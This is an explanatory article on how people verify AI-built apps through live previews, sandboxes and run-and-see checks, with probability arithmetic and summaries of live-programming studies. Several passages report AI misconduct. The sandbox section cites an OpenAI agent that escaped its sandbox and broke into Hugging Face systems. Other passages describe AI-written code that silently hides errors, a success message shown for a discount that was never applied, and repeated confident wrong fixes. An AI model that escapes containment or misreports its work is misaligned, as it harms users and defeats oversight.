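# How users check runnable AI-generated software before trusting it

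## What users see and do when an AI gives them working software

A runnable artifact is AI output that a person can run or use directly, such as a web app, a script, a spreadsheet formula or an interactive chart. Many AI products now run the artifact as well as write it. A live preview beside the chat shows the program running and updates when the code changes. A sandbox isolates the program to limit what it can reach or damage. Someone who has never written code can try a program minutes after asking for it, and decide from what they see whether to keep it, change it or put it online. Researchers have begun to measure how good those decisions are and whether the preview improves them.

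### From prompt to published app

Replit, a company whose AI agent builds and hosts apps, walks beginners through a typical project in its documentation. The project is Gather, a small web app that lists workshops and lets visitors reserve a place. In the first prompt, the user names one outcome, lists what a visitor must be able to do, and leaves login, databases and payments for later. The agent plans, writes, starts and checks the app, which may take a few minutes. When the preview appears, the user tests it as a visitor would by browsing the workshops, opening one, submitting a reservation, looking for a confirmation, using the menu, and shrinking the window to phone width. If something is broken, Replit advises describing the symptom to the agent rather than diagnosing the code. In a second prompt, the user asks for a page called My RSVPs that lists the visitor's reservations. The user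 tries the reservation flow again and can then publish the app.

Replit tells the user to compare the app with the success criteria in the prompt, but the first round of checks covers only what a visitor sees. If Gather confirmed each reservation but filed it under the wrong workshop, it would still pass all six checks. This would be a silent failure, in which the program keeps running and looks normal but does something other than what the user wanted. The second round would probably expose the fault, because the user opens My RSVPs and expects to find the right workshop there. However, that check is possible only because the user happened to ask for that page.

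Other products work in much the same way. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) describes a chat window on the left and an app preview on the right as the convention among existing tools. In *Code for All* (2026), an account of a month-long hackathon for people of all skill levels, the organisers say that users alternate between prompting and playing with the preview until they are happy with the app. They add that a change to one feature sometimes alters another that the user meant to leave alone. A feature that worked three prompts ago may therefore no longer work. In the tests for *FlowCheck* (2026), every app and every system showed at least one failure over successive rounds of changes.

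Lovable, another service that builds web apps from a chat, tells users that "The preview is where you check Lovable's work." It asks them to click every button, submit their forms and try the paths their own users will take. The code runs in a temporary cloud environment that Lovable starts for the project and pauses when the user goes away. Visitors see a separate published version, a snapshot that changes only when the user publishes again. However, the preview and the published app share one backend and one set of data, so a user who deletes records while testing also deletes them from the live app.

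When the user opens the publish dialog, Lovable automatically checks for security flaws in the database's access rules, any tools the app offers to outsiders without sign-in, and known problems in the packages the app depends on. Only a second group of "advanced" checks scans the app's own code for weak permissions and exposed passwords, and these run mostly when the user starts them or on a schedule. If the automatic checks leave critical findings open in an app that uses Lovable's built-in backend, the user can ask the agent to fix them or, unless an administrator has blocked it, publish anyway. Lovable warns that its checks "can't guarantee that your app is secure".

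Some products also let the agent do part of the testing. According to Replit's *App Testing*, the agent can open the app in a real browser, press buttons, fill in forms with made-up data, fix the problems it finds and leave a video of the session. The agent decides when enough has changed to justify a test. The feature is off in Free Mode, which the Gather guide uses.

Users may not know which of these checks has taken place. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched 11,429 conversations about Python programming with a chat assistant that could only exchange text. In 450 of them, they found a prompt that presupposed an ability the assistant lacked, such as browsing the web or running code. The assistant openly refused in only a minority of those cases. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024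 and involved GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, so several of the mistaken expectations would be correct for a product on sale today. Two similar chat windows may still differ in whether anything ran the code before the user saw it, and a user who assumes the code was run has a reason to check it less closely.

### What a sandbox contains

Browser-based products usually sandbox generated software in an iframe, which embeds one web page inside another. When Anthropic released Claude's Artifacts feature to general users in August 2024, its engineers described the design in an interview that Simon Willison (2024) excerpted on his weblog. The browser isolates the generated page in its own process, which protects the user's main Claude session from a malicious artifact. A Content Security Policy, a set of browser-enforced rules on what a page may load or contact, restricts network access. According to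 Anthropic's current documentation for artifacts made in Claude Code, its programming tool, the policy allows programming libraries from five named hosts, typefaces from Google, and nothing from any other outside host. Research tools also use iframes. *VibeJam* (Balepur, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs its preview in one that has no access to the surrounding page.

Agents that work on a person's own computer need stronger isolation. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, groups sandboxes by how they isolate a program. Some share the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, which enforces the limits. Others confine the program inside a language's runtime, as a browser does with web code. A microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine, gives the program a separate kernel, so hostile code would have to escape the virtual machine to reach the host. Prasakis also distinguishes host protection,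 which keeps the program away from the user's files and software, from network protection, which stops it from sending out data the user has placed in the sandbox or attacking other machines. Neither is perfectly secure. Prasakis cites a case in which an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Many people run coding agents locally without a sandbox. In an informal online survey, Prasakis found that fewer than 40% of 68 coding-agent users ran their agents in one. He recruited respondents through his professional network, a startup community and a university course, and treats the figure as anecdotal. People who use a browser-based preview don't have to decide whether to use a sandbox, because the product includes one.

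All this engineering is meant to stop a program from harming the user's machine while they try it. It doesn't check whether the program does what the user wants. A loan calculator with the wrong interest formula can run inside the best microVM without touching any files and still give wrong answers. Users can easily confuse containment with correctness, because a page that opens without errors or warnings inside a familiar product seems to have passed some kind of test.

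A sandbox also doesn't protect users from access they grant on purpose. An artifact can connect to a viewer's other accounts, and once the viewer has approved access, a button on the page may post a message or change a record in the viewer's name. Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* notes that whoever builds an artifact also decides which of its data stays private and which every user can see. A sandbox can't stop a page from showing private entries to the wrong colleagues through storage it has permission to use. Anthropic's *Share artifacts* therefore advises people to treat someone else's artifact as they would a file from an unknown sender.

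### Running the program or reading it

Users have to find out for themselves whether the program is right. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) defines validation as deciding whether generated code matches the programmer's intent. It separates validation by examination, which means reading the code, from validation by execution, which means running it and looking at what it does. In the research it reviews, which dates from the first years of AI code completion, programmers ran generated code less often than they skimmed it, because running it took longer and interrupted their work.

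With a live preview, running the program takes no effort, while reading it may mean working through thousands of unfamiliar lines. Some interfaces prevent users from reading the code at all. The platform built for *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* deliberately blurs the code as it streams, so participants can see only that it is progressing. In such settings, users often rely on a run-and-see check, in which they run the program once or a few times and accept it if nothing looks wrong.

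Users can misjudge AI output in two ways. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, as when the owner of Gather publishes the version that misfiles reservations. Under-reliance means rejecting or failing to use correct output. It gets less attention but also does harm. Ferdowsi and colleagues note that programmers who lose trust in an assistant may abandon it. An interface that made users suspicious of everything would prevent over-reliance, but it would be useless because they would also distrust correct output.

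Psychologists studied the first of these errors, automation bias, long before chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates its effects into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A user may make an error of commission by publishing software because the agent reported that everything works, or an error of omission by never looking for a fault because no error message appeared. Polished output makes the bias worse. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that fluent explanations and well-structured code can make an answer look more reliable than it is.

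### Who does the checking

On 2 February 2025, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for judging software mainly by running it, in a post that Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. Karpathy described asking an AI editor for changes, accepting all of them without reading the diffs (the lists of changed lines), and pasting error messages back in until they went away. He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". In *Vibe Coding*, the software writer Martin Fowler (2026) uses the term in the same strict sense, for trying a program out and prompting for changes without looking at any of the code. Fowler observes that people with no knowledge of programming can work this way, but he would confine it to disposable software for a limited audience.

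In practice, vibe coding involves more checking than its definition implies. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) analysed more than eight hours of video in which programmers built software while thinking aloud. They reviewed the AI's code, accepted or rejected it, tested the app, and then refined the prompt or repaired the code by hand. One viewer of a live session objected that "code review is not vibe coding". The sample was small and included only experienced programmers. They were also performing for an audience, which led one of them to skip a test and "just wing it". A literature review a year later, *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), also found more checking than the original idea implies, but no evidence on which way of working gives better software.

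Some professionals are less attentive, and the tools have spread well beyond them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told Platformer that the company is hiring engineers who look at the code only when it is about to go live. Designers and product managers also use the tools, and several of those interviewed for *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) had begun skipping polished mockups and going straight to working prototypes. *AI-Assisted and Low-Code Development in Practice* (Uddin, 2026) describes a commercial social-media app of about 150,000 lines, built almost entirely with Lovable, that has no automated tests. Many users have no technical background. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Replit's Michele Catasta started from the premise that the company's users cannot be expected to supervise software development. Lovable (2026), announcing its automatic security scan, described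 builders who lack both the expertise and the patience for security.

Programmers can use a preview as a quick check alongside the slower one of reading the code, but for people who cannot read code, the preview is almost the only way to check the software. Findings about programmers may therefore not apply to people who cannot read code.

### More errors caught, or more confidence?

Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* gives reason to expect a preview to help. It found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Although a preview is not an explanation, it makes one kind of checking very easy, so people may do more of it.

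By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues cite studies from before language models in which people who programmed their own spreadsheets were far more likely to judge a wrong value correct than a correct value wrong. Seeing the spreadsheet produce values made these people more confident in it, even with no indication of whether the values were right.

Experiments on previews have to measure separately how many errors people catch and how sure they are of the result. Confidence alone doesn't show whether a preview helped, since it can reasonably rise with accuracy and should fall when the preview exposes a real bug. The concern is an illusion of verification, in which a check raises the user's confidence more than it raises the chance that the program is correct. To detect this, researchers need to know which programs were wrong, what people concluded about them with and without the preview, and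 how confident they were in each case.

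## What a successful run can and cannot prove

Software testers have long asked how far a clean run should raise a user's confidence. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) described a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying every possible multiplication, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Any practical test therefore covers a negligible share of the cases and may miss whole classes of awkward ones. Dijkstra concluded that people can use program testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

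Dijkstra drew that conclusion about black boxes, meaning mechanisms whose insides the tester ignores. His remedy was to look inside, and to build programs with a structure that people can reason about. Someone who can't read code doesn't have that option. But testing can prove some very small programs correct. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's remark, points out that a tester can do this by trying every input when the set is finite. A page that gives the number of days in each month of 2026 has twelve inputs, which a user can check in a minute. An app with accounts and saved data is different because its response also depends on everything users did earlier, so each input is effectively a whole history of actions.

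### Knowing the right answer

After a run, somebody still has to decide whether the result is right. In software testing, a test oracle is whatever tells testers the correct result. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. The survey found that researchers had made many advances in generating test inputs automatically but far fewer in judging the outputs. Without a written specification or automatic check, a person has to judge the output from their own expectations and knowledge of the subject.

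Suppose an AI builds a loan calculator, and the user enters $200,000 over 25 years at 6% a year, charged monthly. The correct payment is about $1,289 a month, but a program that calculates one payment per year and divides it by twelve gives about $1,304. Both figures look reasonable, so a user who doesn't know the right answer could try fifty loans without noticing anything wrong.

The user can find an oracle elsewhere, for instance by entering the same loan into a bank's calculator. Testers also check known relationships between results, a method called metamorphic testing. Doubling the loan should double the payment, and a user can check that without knowing either correct payment. However, the faulty calculator passes this test too, because its incorrect payment also doubles. Choosing inputs that are easy to judge also helps. Barr and colleagues describe an experiment in which people evaluated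 tests faster and more accurately when the test text resembled real language.

Users can recognise some failures, such as crashes, without special knowledge. Barr and colleagues call the general knowledge that a crash is nearly always a fault an "implicit oracle", and checking a program by running it depends heavily on this knowledge. AI-generated code may make failures harder to see. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting such code, describes a pattern engineers notice when working with AI coding tools, in which the program catches an error, hides it and carries on in a degraded state. For example, a weather page might show yesterday's forecast instead of an error message when its data source fails. *AIRA* suggests that AI tools favour such code because a visible crash looks like the worst outcome.

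Tests written by an AI don't necessarily supply the missing oracle. *FlowCheck* points out that tools that generate tests from existing code may take their expected results from what the code already does. Such a tool could read the faulty loan calculator, record $1,304 as the expected answer and report a pass.

Outside programming, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses a similar idea to classify conversations with AI. It counts a failure as invisible when the output was wrong or inadequate and the user neither caught it nor reacted. Such a user "walks away with a false sense of success".

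### How many tries it takes

Now suppose the user would recognise any wrong result. A fault shows on a share p of the inputs, and the user tries n of them at random. Each try misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all n tries miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching it at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault shows on 1% of inputs, five tries have about a 5% chance of catching it, and 300 tries have about a 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes 3/p tries, where p is the fraction of inputs that show the fault.

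| Share of inputs that show the fault | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 300 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | over 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 26% |

A few tries are thus better for finding frequent faults than rare ones. Rare faults still matter once other people use the app. If the owner tries it five times and then 200 visitors each use it once, a fault that occurs in 1% of uses has a 5% chance of appearing to the owner and an 87% chance of appearing to at least one visitor.

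Real users also miss some of the wrong results they see. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) defines the coverage of an oracle, here the user, as the probability that it rejects a result it should reject. If a user recognises one wrong result in five, the 1% fault is effectively a 0.2% fault, and 300 tries have only about a 45% chance of catching it. The chance is lower for the loan calculator, because a user who can't tell whether $1,304 or $1,289 is correct on the first try still can't on the three-hundredth.

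The formula holds only if the tries are independent and resemble the way people will use the program. Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, doubted that testers could meet the second condition for large programs. One part of a program may be sound and another badly written, so success in a frequently used part reveals little about a part people seldom use. Someone testing their own app is likely to enter familiar data and follow the steps they imagined when writing the prompt. Their tries may also overlap, since five reservations for the same workshop under the same name are closer to one independent test than to five.

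Asking the AI to try again isn't an independent check either. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gave four AI models 50 real software bugs to fix, five times each, and ran the projects' own tests on the results. For 19 of the bugs, GPT-5 submitted a fix every time and every fix failed. The five wrong fixes for a bug were far more alike than fixes for unrelated bugs, which suggests that the model had misread the problem in the same way each time. A user comparing the five attempts could have mistaken their agreement for confirmation. Mehta also gave the models bugs that someone had already fixed, and all four edited the correct code on 60% to 90% of runs. A user who asks for another fix as a precaution may therefore break something that worked. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

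Some faults will not appear however many times a user repeats the same test. Suppose that Gather, the workshop app from Replit's guide, lets any signed-in visitor open anyone else's reservations. If the owner tests it from one account, and every reservation in the system belongs to that account, a correct app and a faulty one show the same screen. For this tester p is zero, so the formula gives zero for every value of n. With a second account, the owner would find the fault on the first attempt to open the other account's reservations. This kind of fault is common in practice. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) lists broken access control among the main risks in the deployed apps it examined.

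Hamlet compared biased testing to drawing balls from an urn to learn their colour. If the urn holds brass and steel balls and the tester draws with a magnet, every ball drawn will be silver, so the draws are weak evidence that the rest are silver too. Hamlet showed that when testing neglects some of the possible inputs, no overall sample, however large, gives as much confidence as testing those inputs directly. A user therefore gains more from running the software once under new conditions than from repeating the same kind of run many times.

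Repairs make later clean runs less informative. Bertolino and Strigini observe that debugging tends to remove the faults that show most often, so the faults that remain are harder to find with the same kind of test. When a user keeps prompting until the preview looks right, the agent fixes the faults the user can see, and any that remain are mostly ones that this user's way of testing doesn't reveal.

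### How much a clean run should change the user's mind

To judge how likely an app is to be correct after a clean run, a user needs to know how often such runs expose flaws and how likely the app was to be correct beforehand. Suppose 70 of 100 apps are correct and all 70 run cleanly. If 80% of the 30 flawed apps also run cleanly, that adds 24 clean runs, for a total of 94. A clean run then raises the chance that an app is correct from 70% to only about 74% (70 of 94). If only 20% of the flawed apps run cleanly, the total is 76, and the chance rises to about 92%.

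In general, with a starting probability r that the app is right and a probability q that a flawed app passes:

chance that the app is right after a clean run = r / (r + (1 − r) × q)

At q = 1, where flawed apps always pass, a clean run doesn't change the probability that the app is correct. This is the case for privacy between accounts when the owner tests Gather from one account. A failed run has a much larger effect, which is the asymmetry Dijkstra described. Every correct app passes in this example, so one failure takes the probability from 70% to zero.

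Repeating the check helps only if it gives the flaw a new chance to appear. If a flawed app has an 80% chance of passing each run (q), five independent clean runs would raise the probability that the app is free of the flaw from 70% to about 88%. If the same flawed apps pass every time because the user keeps doing the same thing, the probability stays at 74%, the same as after one clean run.

These numbers let us measure an illusion of verification. Suppose users are 70% confident on average before trying an app and 90% confident after a clean run. If flawed apps pass 80% of the time, the run justified a rise of about 4 percentage points, but the users' confidence rose by 20, so the illusion is about 16 points. If flawed apps pass only 20% of the time, the same users are slightly too cautious, because 92% confidence would have been justified. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has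 to plant known faults and count how many flawed programs pass the users' own checks.

The starting estimate matters too, and users can easily get it wrong. Dijkstra noted that if each of N parts is right with probability p, the whole program is right with probability about p^N. If each part is 99% likely to be right, an app of 35 parts has about a 70% chance of being entirely right, and an app of 100 parts about a 37% chance. Larger apps therefore deserve less initial trust, even if the AI writes each part equally well.

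The chance that an app is right after passing all 300 tries also depends on how likely it was to be right beforehand. If 5% of flawed apps survive the tests, an app that started with a 10% chance of being right ends at 69%, while one that started at 95% ends above 99%. Users might misread the 95% detection rate as a 95% chance that the app is right. Bertolino and Strigini criticised earlier researchers for judging software by a confidence figure of this kind, because two programs can have the same figure and deserve different amounts of trust.

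Code that passes functional tests can still be insecure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the functionally correct code that agents wrote for its benchmark. The benchmark was designed to measure security, so the share could be quite different for a simple page that stores no data.

### A discount that never reaches the total

*FlowCheck* gives an example of a fault that the user is fully able to catch. Someone asks an agent to add promotional codes to a shopping app, and the agent creates a text box and an "Apply" button. When a shopper enters SAVE20 and presses the button, the program reads the cart total from the browser's storage and multiplies it by 0.8. It then writes "Discount applied!" on the page but never displays or saves the reduced total. A $50 cart therefore stays at $50, although the program correctly calculated $40.

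This fault occurs every time someone uses the discount code, so repeated tries aren't needed to expose it, and most people can work out 20% off $50. Catching the fault depends on checking the total after reading the message. A user who accepts the message as proof is using the program's own report as the oracle.

A partial repair could make the fault harder to find. If the agent displayed the new total but still didn't save it, the page would show $40 until someone reloaded it. A user who only compared the prices before and after pressing the button would pass the app. *FlowCheck*'s tool would flag both versions by tracing in the code whether the discount reaches the displayed and the saved total.

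### Which failures a user could see

*FlowCheck*, published in October 2026, examined what kinds of silent failure occur in practice. Three AI systems (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the commercial service Lovable) each built the same four apps: a scheduler for workshop speakers, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. Each app went through four scripted stages: a first version, an added feature, a reorganisation and a change to an existing feature. The researchers used the same prompts for every system, wrote down what they expected before generating anything, and checked the result by hand after each stage. They found 23 distinct failures, which they grouped into five categories by what had gone wrong.

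Sorting their examples by what a user would have to do to notice them gives a different order:

| What exposes the failure | Example | *FlowCheck*'s category |
|---|---|---|
| Using the feature once | Clicking a thumbnail opens a different image | Surface-level correctness |
| Using the feature once | Dropping a card on the archive area doesn't archive it | Missing implied functionality |
| Adding a particular item | A promo code fails when the cart holds a limited-edition product | Surface-level correctness |
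| Adding a second item | A second link between tasks rewrites the first | Breaking changes after modification |
| Reloading the page | Saved favourites now point to different images | Incomplete persistence |
| Looking at old features after a later edit | Task cards no longer show their status | Breaking changes after modification |
| Trying something forbidden after a later edit | A speaker can occupy two slots at once | Dropped constraints across iterations |

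A user could see all of these failures in the running app without reading any code, which is encouraging for checking by execution. In 11 of the 23, the user's action was not correctly connected to an effect on the screen or in saved data. Still, running the app would probably reveal only some of the failures to a given user. The wrong image is hard to miss if the thumbnails look different, but someone who archives a card with the separate, working button would not discover that dragging fails.

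All three galleries stored favourites by their position in the list, without recording which image each one was. The page still had favourites after a reload, so a user who checked only for that might be satisfied. To catch the fault, the user has to remember which images they chose. The reload failure in Lovable's scheduler was more obvious because both the speaker list and the schedule disappeared.

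Failures that follow a later edit are harder still to catch, because the user has to go back to something they have already checked. All three systems at first enforced a rule that a speaker could hold only one slot, but dropped it when the researchers asked for slots that could hold several speakers. The new feature worked, so a user who tested only that would see a success. To find the missing rule, they would have to try booking one speaker twice, knowing that the app should refuse. The task boards also began letting tasks jump from "not started" to "finished", which an earlier prompt had ruled out.

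Bertolino and Strigini describe a stricter practice for software that has to be extremely reliable, in which testing restarts after any fix and only tests run since the last change count towards release. By that standard, a user would have to discount all clean runs made before the latest prompt. Few people would repeat every check after a change as small as a new button colour, but a user could keep a short list of the most important rules and try to break each one after a larger change.

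The study can't establish how common these failures are or how often users miss them. It covers four small apps, checked by researchers who had written down the correct behaviour in advance. DeepSeek V3 was also an old model by the time the study appeared.

Some faults stay hidden no matter how thoroughly someone uses the app for its intended purpose. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) collected 1,030 results from seven agent systems working on security-related coding tasks. They confirmed 170 cases in which the code ran and passed the available functional checks but was insecure. All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, so the rate may not apply to current agents. In one case, the program built a system command from text supplied from outside, which could let an attacker add their own commands. The agent limited the length of the text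 and renamed some variables but left the dangerous command in place. The tests passed because they contained only harmless text. To find this fault by running the program, a user would have to enter an attack and recognize that it had worked.

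## Experiments on showing people a program as it runs

Ferdowsi and colleagues tested whether seeing more of a running program helps people judge AI-written code. They used LEAP, a Python editor that displays the values inside a program while it runs. LEAP used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022 that wrote much worse code than current models do.

### The LEAP experiment

A programmer using LEAP describes the code they want in a comment and asks the AI for suggestions, five of which appear in a side panel. Pressing a Preview button inserts the chosen suggestion into the editor, runs it, and shows the variables' values at each line. These values update as the programmer edits the code, a technique known as live programming. For a comparison group, the researchers switched off the live values and added a Run button that ran the program and showed only its printed output.

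The 17 participants were 15 students and two professional engineers. Eight worked with live values and nine with the Run button. Everyone received the same five suggestions for each of two tasks and had ten minutes per task.

In the bigram task, participants needed a function that finds the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string and, if several pairs tie, returns the one that comes first alphabetically. None of the five suggestions was right, and the most convincing ones counted the pairs correctly but did not apply the rule about ties. In the pandas task, named after a Python library for handling tables, participants had to fill in missing values in a table of dogs with the average for dogs of the same size and then compute some statistics. Two of the five suggestions were right.

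Ferdowsi and colleagues counted a judgment as successful if the participant submitted correct code, or ran out of time while repairing a fault they had correctly identified. They found six failures, all in the group without live values. Three people accepted a wrong answer to the bigram task, which is over-reliance. In the pandas task, three people ran out of time before working out which suggestions were right. The researchers classed this as under-reliance, although these people failed to reach a decision about correct code rather than rejecting it.

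| | Bigram, live values | Bigram, Run button | Pandas, live values | Pandas, Run button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to judge the suggestions correctly | 0 of 8 | 3 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 9 |
| Median share of time in the suggestion panel | 24.7% | 36.6% | 14.1% | 30.5% |
| Median response on being confident the code works for inputs already seen | Agree | Strongly agree | Agree | Agree |
| Same, for inputs not yet seen | Neutral | Agree | Neutral | Neutral |

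The difference in failures was not statistically significant (p = .206 for each task). If three failures fell at random among 17 people, all three would land in the same group about one time in five. One participant failed both tasks, so the six failures came from five people. That means five of the nine people in one group failed at least one task, compared with none of the eight in the other, and chance would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time. But Ferdowsi and colleagues didn't report this comparison, and it combines two opposite mistakes. Their conclusion that live values lead to more accurate judgments is plausible, but 17 participants are too few to establish it.

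Live values had a clearer effect on how people worked. In the pandas task, participants with live values spent about half as large a share of their time in the suggestion panel as those without (p = .02). The researchers used this share as a proxy for time spent reading code. Participants with live values also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration, and felt more successful. In the bigram task, the differences in reading time (p = .14) and mental load were not statistically significant.

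Participants gave two reasons for treating the tasks differently. The pandas code used unfamiliar commands, so they learned little from reading it, and they thought it only had to work on the table in front of them. They expected the bigram function to work on any string and cared more about how it was written. A correct result on one input therefore reassured them less in the bigram task.

Live values did not make people significantly more confident in either task. In the bigram task, median confidence ratings were lower with live values, though these differences could also be due to chance (p = .097 for inputs already seen and .201 for others). An illusion of verification would have raised confidence. Some people in the live group had good reason for doubt, because they had found the fault but run out of time trying to fix it. Still, the groups were so small that the study could easily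 have missed a moderate rise in confidence, and the researchers did not report the confidence ratings of the three people who accepted wrong code.

In the bigram task, the median completion time was almost four minutes longer with live values than with a Run button, but ten seconds shorter once the researchers excluded people who had submitted wrong solutions. Part of the Run-button group's apparent speed came from people who stopped before noticing that their code was wrong.

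### Why intermediate values helped

The sample input in the bigram task already contained a tie, but a wrong answer was hard to recognise. For example, if the string is "agtgagtg", the pairs ag, gt and tg each occur twice. The correct answer is ag, but a program that keeps the last of the tied pairs returns tg, which looks reasonable. A person who sees only the output has to count the pairs by hand to reject it. If the editor also shows the program's tally, the person can see three pairs with a count of two and remember to check the rule about ties.

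Five of the eight people with live values found the fault by noticing the equal counts. The other three relied on their own test cases and on reading the code. Five people in the Run-button group also found the fault, but only one of them did so from intermediate values. One other person in that group wrote the function from scratch, and the remaining three missed the fault.

One of those three never ran the code. The other two ran a single suggestion on the sample input and accepted it, a typical run-and-see check. If they had run the other suggestions too, they would have seen different answers to the same problem. One of them also chose a suggestion partly because of its comments. It began with a comment about resolving ties alphabetically, but the code below did not resolve them that way.

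In the pandas task, Run-button users had trouble seeing the values they wanted. One person ran several suggestions but saw output from only one, because the others contained no print statement. Another added a print statement to every suggestion, ran them all and then lost track of them, saying "I forgot which ones looked decent." With live values, both could have switched between suggestions and seen the results immediately.

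An app preview is closer to LEAP's Run button than to its live values. It starts the program automatically, which might have helped the person who never ran the code, but it normally shows only how the finished program behaves. *Usable Live Programming* (McDirmid, 2013) described the same limit in many live programming systems of the time, where programmers edited a running program until its output looked right, without seeing many of the intermediate results that mattered. In the Gather workshop app, a preview would show the visitor's confirmation message, while a display like LEAP's could also show which workshop the program had attached to the reservation.

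For some tasks, seeing the final output is enough to check the code. In another part of the LEAP experiment, about half the participants used the AI to draw a chart. People with and without live values spent almost the same share of their time in the suggestion panel (8.1% and 8.7%). Ferdowsi and colleagues suggest that the chart already showed what each line of code did, so the live values added little. By the same reasoning, a preview should work well for checking colours, labels and layout, and less well for calculations, saved data and access rules.

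LEAP's participants also knew Python, so they could connect a value on the screen to the line that produced it. Someone with no programming experience might find this difficult. The tasks were small and self-contained. A large app would produce far more values than anyone could look through, so an interface would have to choose which to show.

### Live programming before AI assistants

Researchers tested live feedback on human-written programs long before LEAP. In *Does Continuous Visual Feedback Aid Debugging in Direct-Manipulation Programming Systems?*, Wilcox, Atwood and colleagues (1997) asked 29 computer science students to debug two programs in Forms/3, a visual language that works much like a spreadsheet. Each student debugged one program with immediate feedback. For the other, they had to press a button and wait 90 seconds to see the effect of their changes. The students corrected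 61.3% of the planted bugs with live feedback and 60.0% without it, yet 75% of them said they were more confident about the program they had debugged live.

Confidence rose with live feedback without any overall gain in accuracy, but the results differed between the two programs. In a program that calculated the valid combinations for a lock, students corrected 70.7% of the bugs with live feedback and 58.6% without it, a significant improvement. In a program that drew numbers like those on a digital clock, they corrected 55.1% with live feedback and 60.9% without it, a difference that could be chance. The overall result looks like an illusion of verification, but some of the extra confidence may have been justified for the lock program. Wilcox and colleagues did not report whether the students who felt more confident were the ones who had left bugs behind.

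Live feedback also led students to start sooner and make more changes, about 17 per program compared with eight when they had to wait. But they did not fix a larger share of the bugs they tried to fix, with 77% fixed with live feedback and 80% without it. People who repeatedly prompt an AI and check the preview may work by similar quick trial and error, although nobody in this experiment used AI.

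*An experimental study of the impact of visual semantic feedback* compared novice programmers who had no feedback, feedback on request, or a display that updated at every keystroke. Both kinds of feedback led to significantly fewer errors than none, but the automatic display was no better than feedback on request. For checking AI-written software, this favours an easy Run button over a preview that updates automatically. However, *Does Task Complexity Moderate the Benefits of Liveness?* (Rein, Ramson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same experiment's results, from 57 students, as too spread out to show any significant effect.

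In *How Live Coding Affects Developers’ Coding Behavior*, Krämer, Kurz and colleagues studied ten people writing JavaScript, half of whom saw live values beside each line. The live group fixed the bugs they introduced after an average of 5.6 minutes, compared with 18.5 for the other group, but didn't introduce significantly fewer bugs or finish their tasks significantly sooner. Everyone in the live group said the tool had made them more confident that their code was correct, a question the researchers didn't ask the other group. Faster repairs may have justified that confidence, but the researchers didn't report how many bugs remained in the finished programs, so we can't tell.

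Rein and colleagues ran an experiment with 37 software engineering students who had spent at least nine months using a live programming environment. The students repaired planted faults in a game of about 3,000 lines, sometimes with live inspection tools and sometimes without. They were faster with the tools (p = .04). Part of the difference may have come from taking away tools the students were used to.

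Almost all of the students' repairs were correct in both conditions, so the experiment couldn't show whether the tools improved accuracy. Only two of 148 attempts ended in a wrong repair, one with live tools and one without. In another 15, the student ran out of time, five with live tools and ten without. Rein and colleagues told the students that each program contained exactly one fault and that they should finish a task only when they would be willing to commit the change to a project. Under those instructions, the students preferred to keep working until the hour was up. A user trying a new app doesn't know how many faults it has, if any, and can stop as soon as it seems to work.

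### ShellVis and the value of a safe trial

Live programming is risky when a program changes files, because running it after every edit can repeat a mistake on real data. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) addresses this problem for shell scripts, which are lists of commands for a computer's operating system. The tool reruns a script whenever the user saves it. The script can read the user's real files, but ShellVis diverts anything it writes into a separate layer, leaving the originals unchanged.

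ShellVis then shows what each command did, including its output, any changed variables, and the files it created, altered or deleted. When a command repeats, the user can move a slider to see each repetition. The sandbox limits damage, and because it collects the script's changes in one place, it also gives the user evidence about whether the script does what they intended.

One study task shows how this can help with AI-written code. Participants received a script, presented as the work of a code assistant, that was supposed to delete the folders of users who had closed their accounts. The list of names contained a blank line. At that line, the delete command has no folder name, so it deletes the folder containing every user's data. ShellVis shows this deletion beside the command that causes it and leaves the real folders intact.

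Seven men aged 28 to 42, with one to 20 years of shell experience, tried ShellVis on four tasks. On average, they rated the sandbox's helpfulness 5.0 out of 5 and gave the line-by-line feedback the same score. Several mentioned comfort or confidence, and one said that with ShellVis he could "just very confidently run the entire script".

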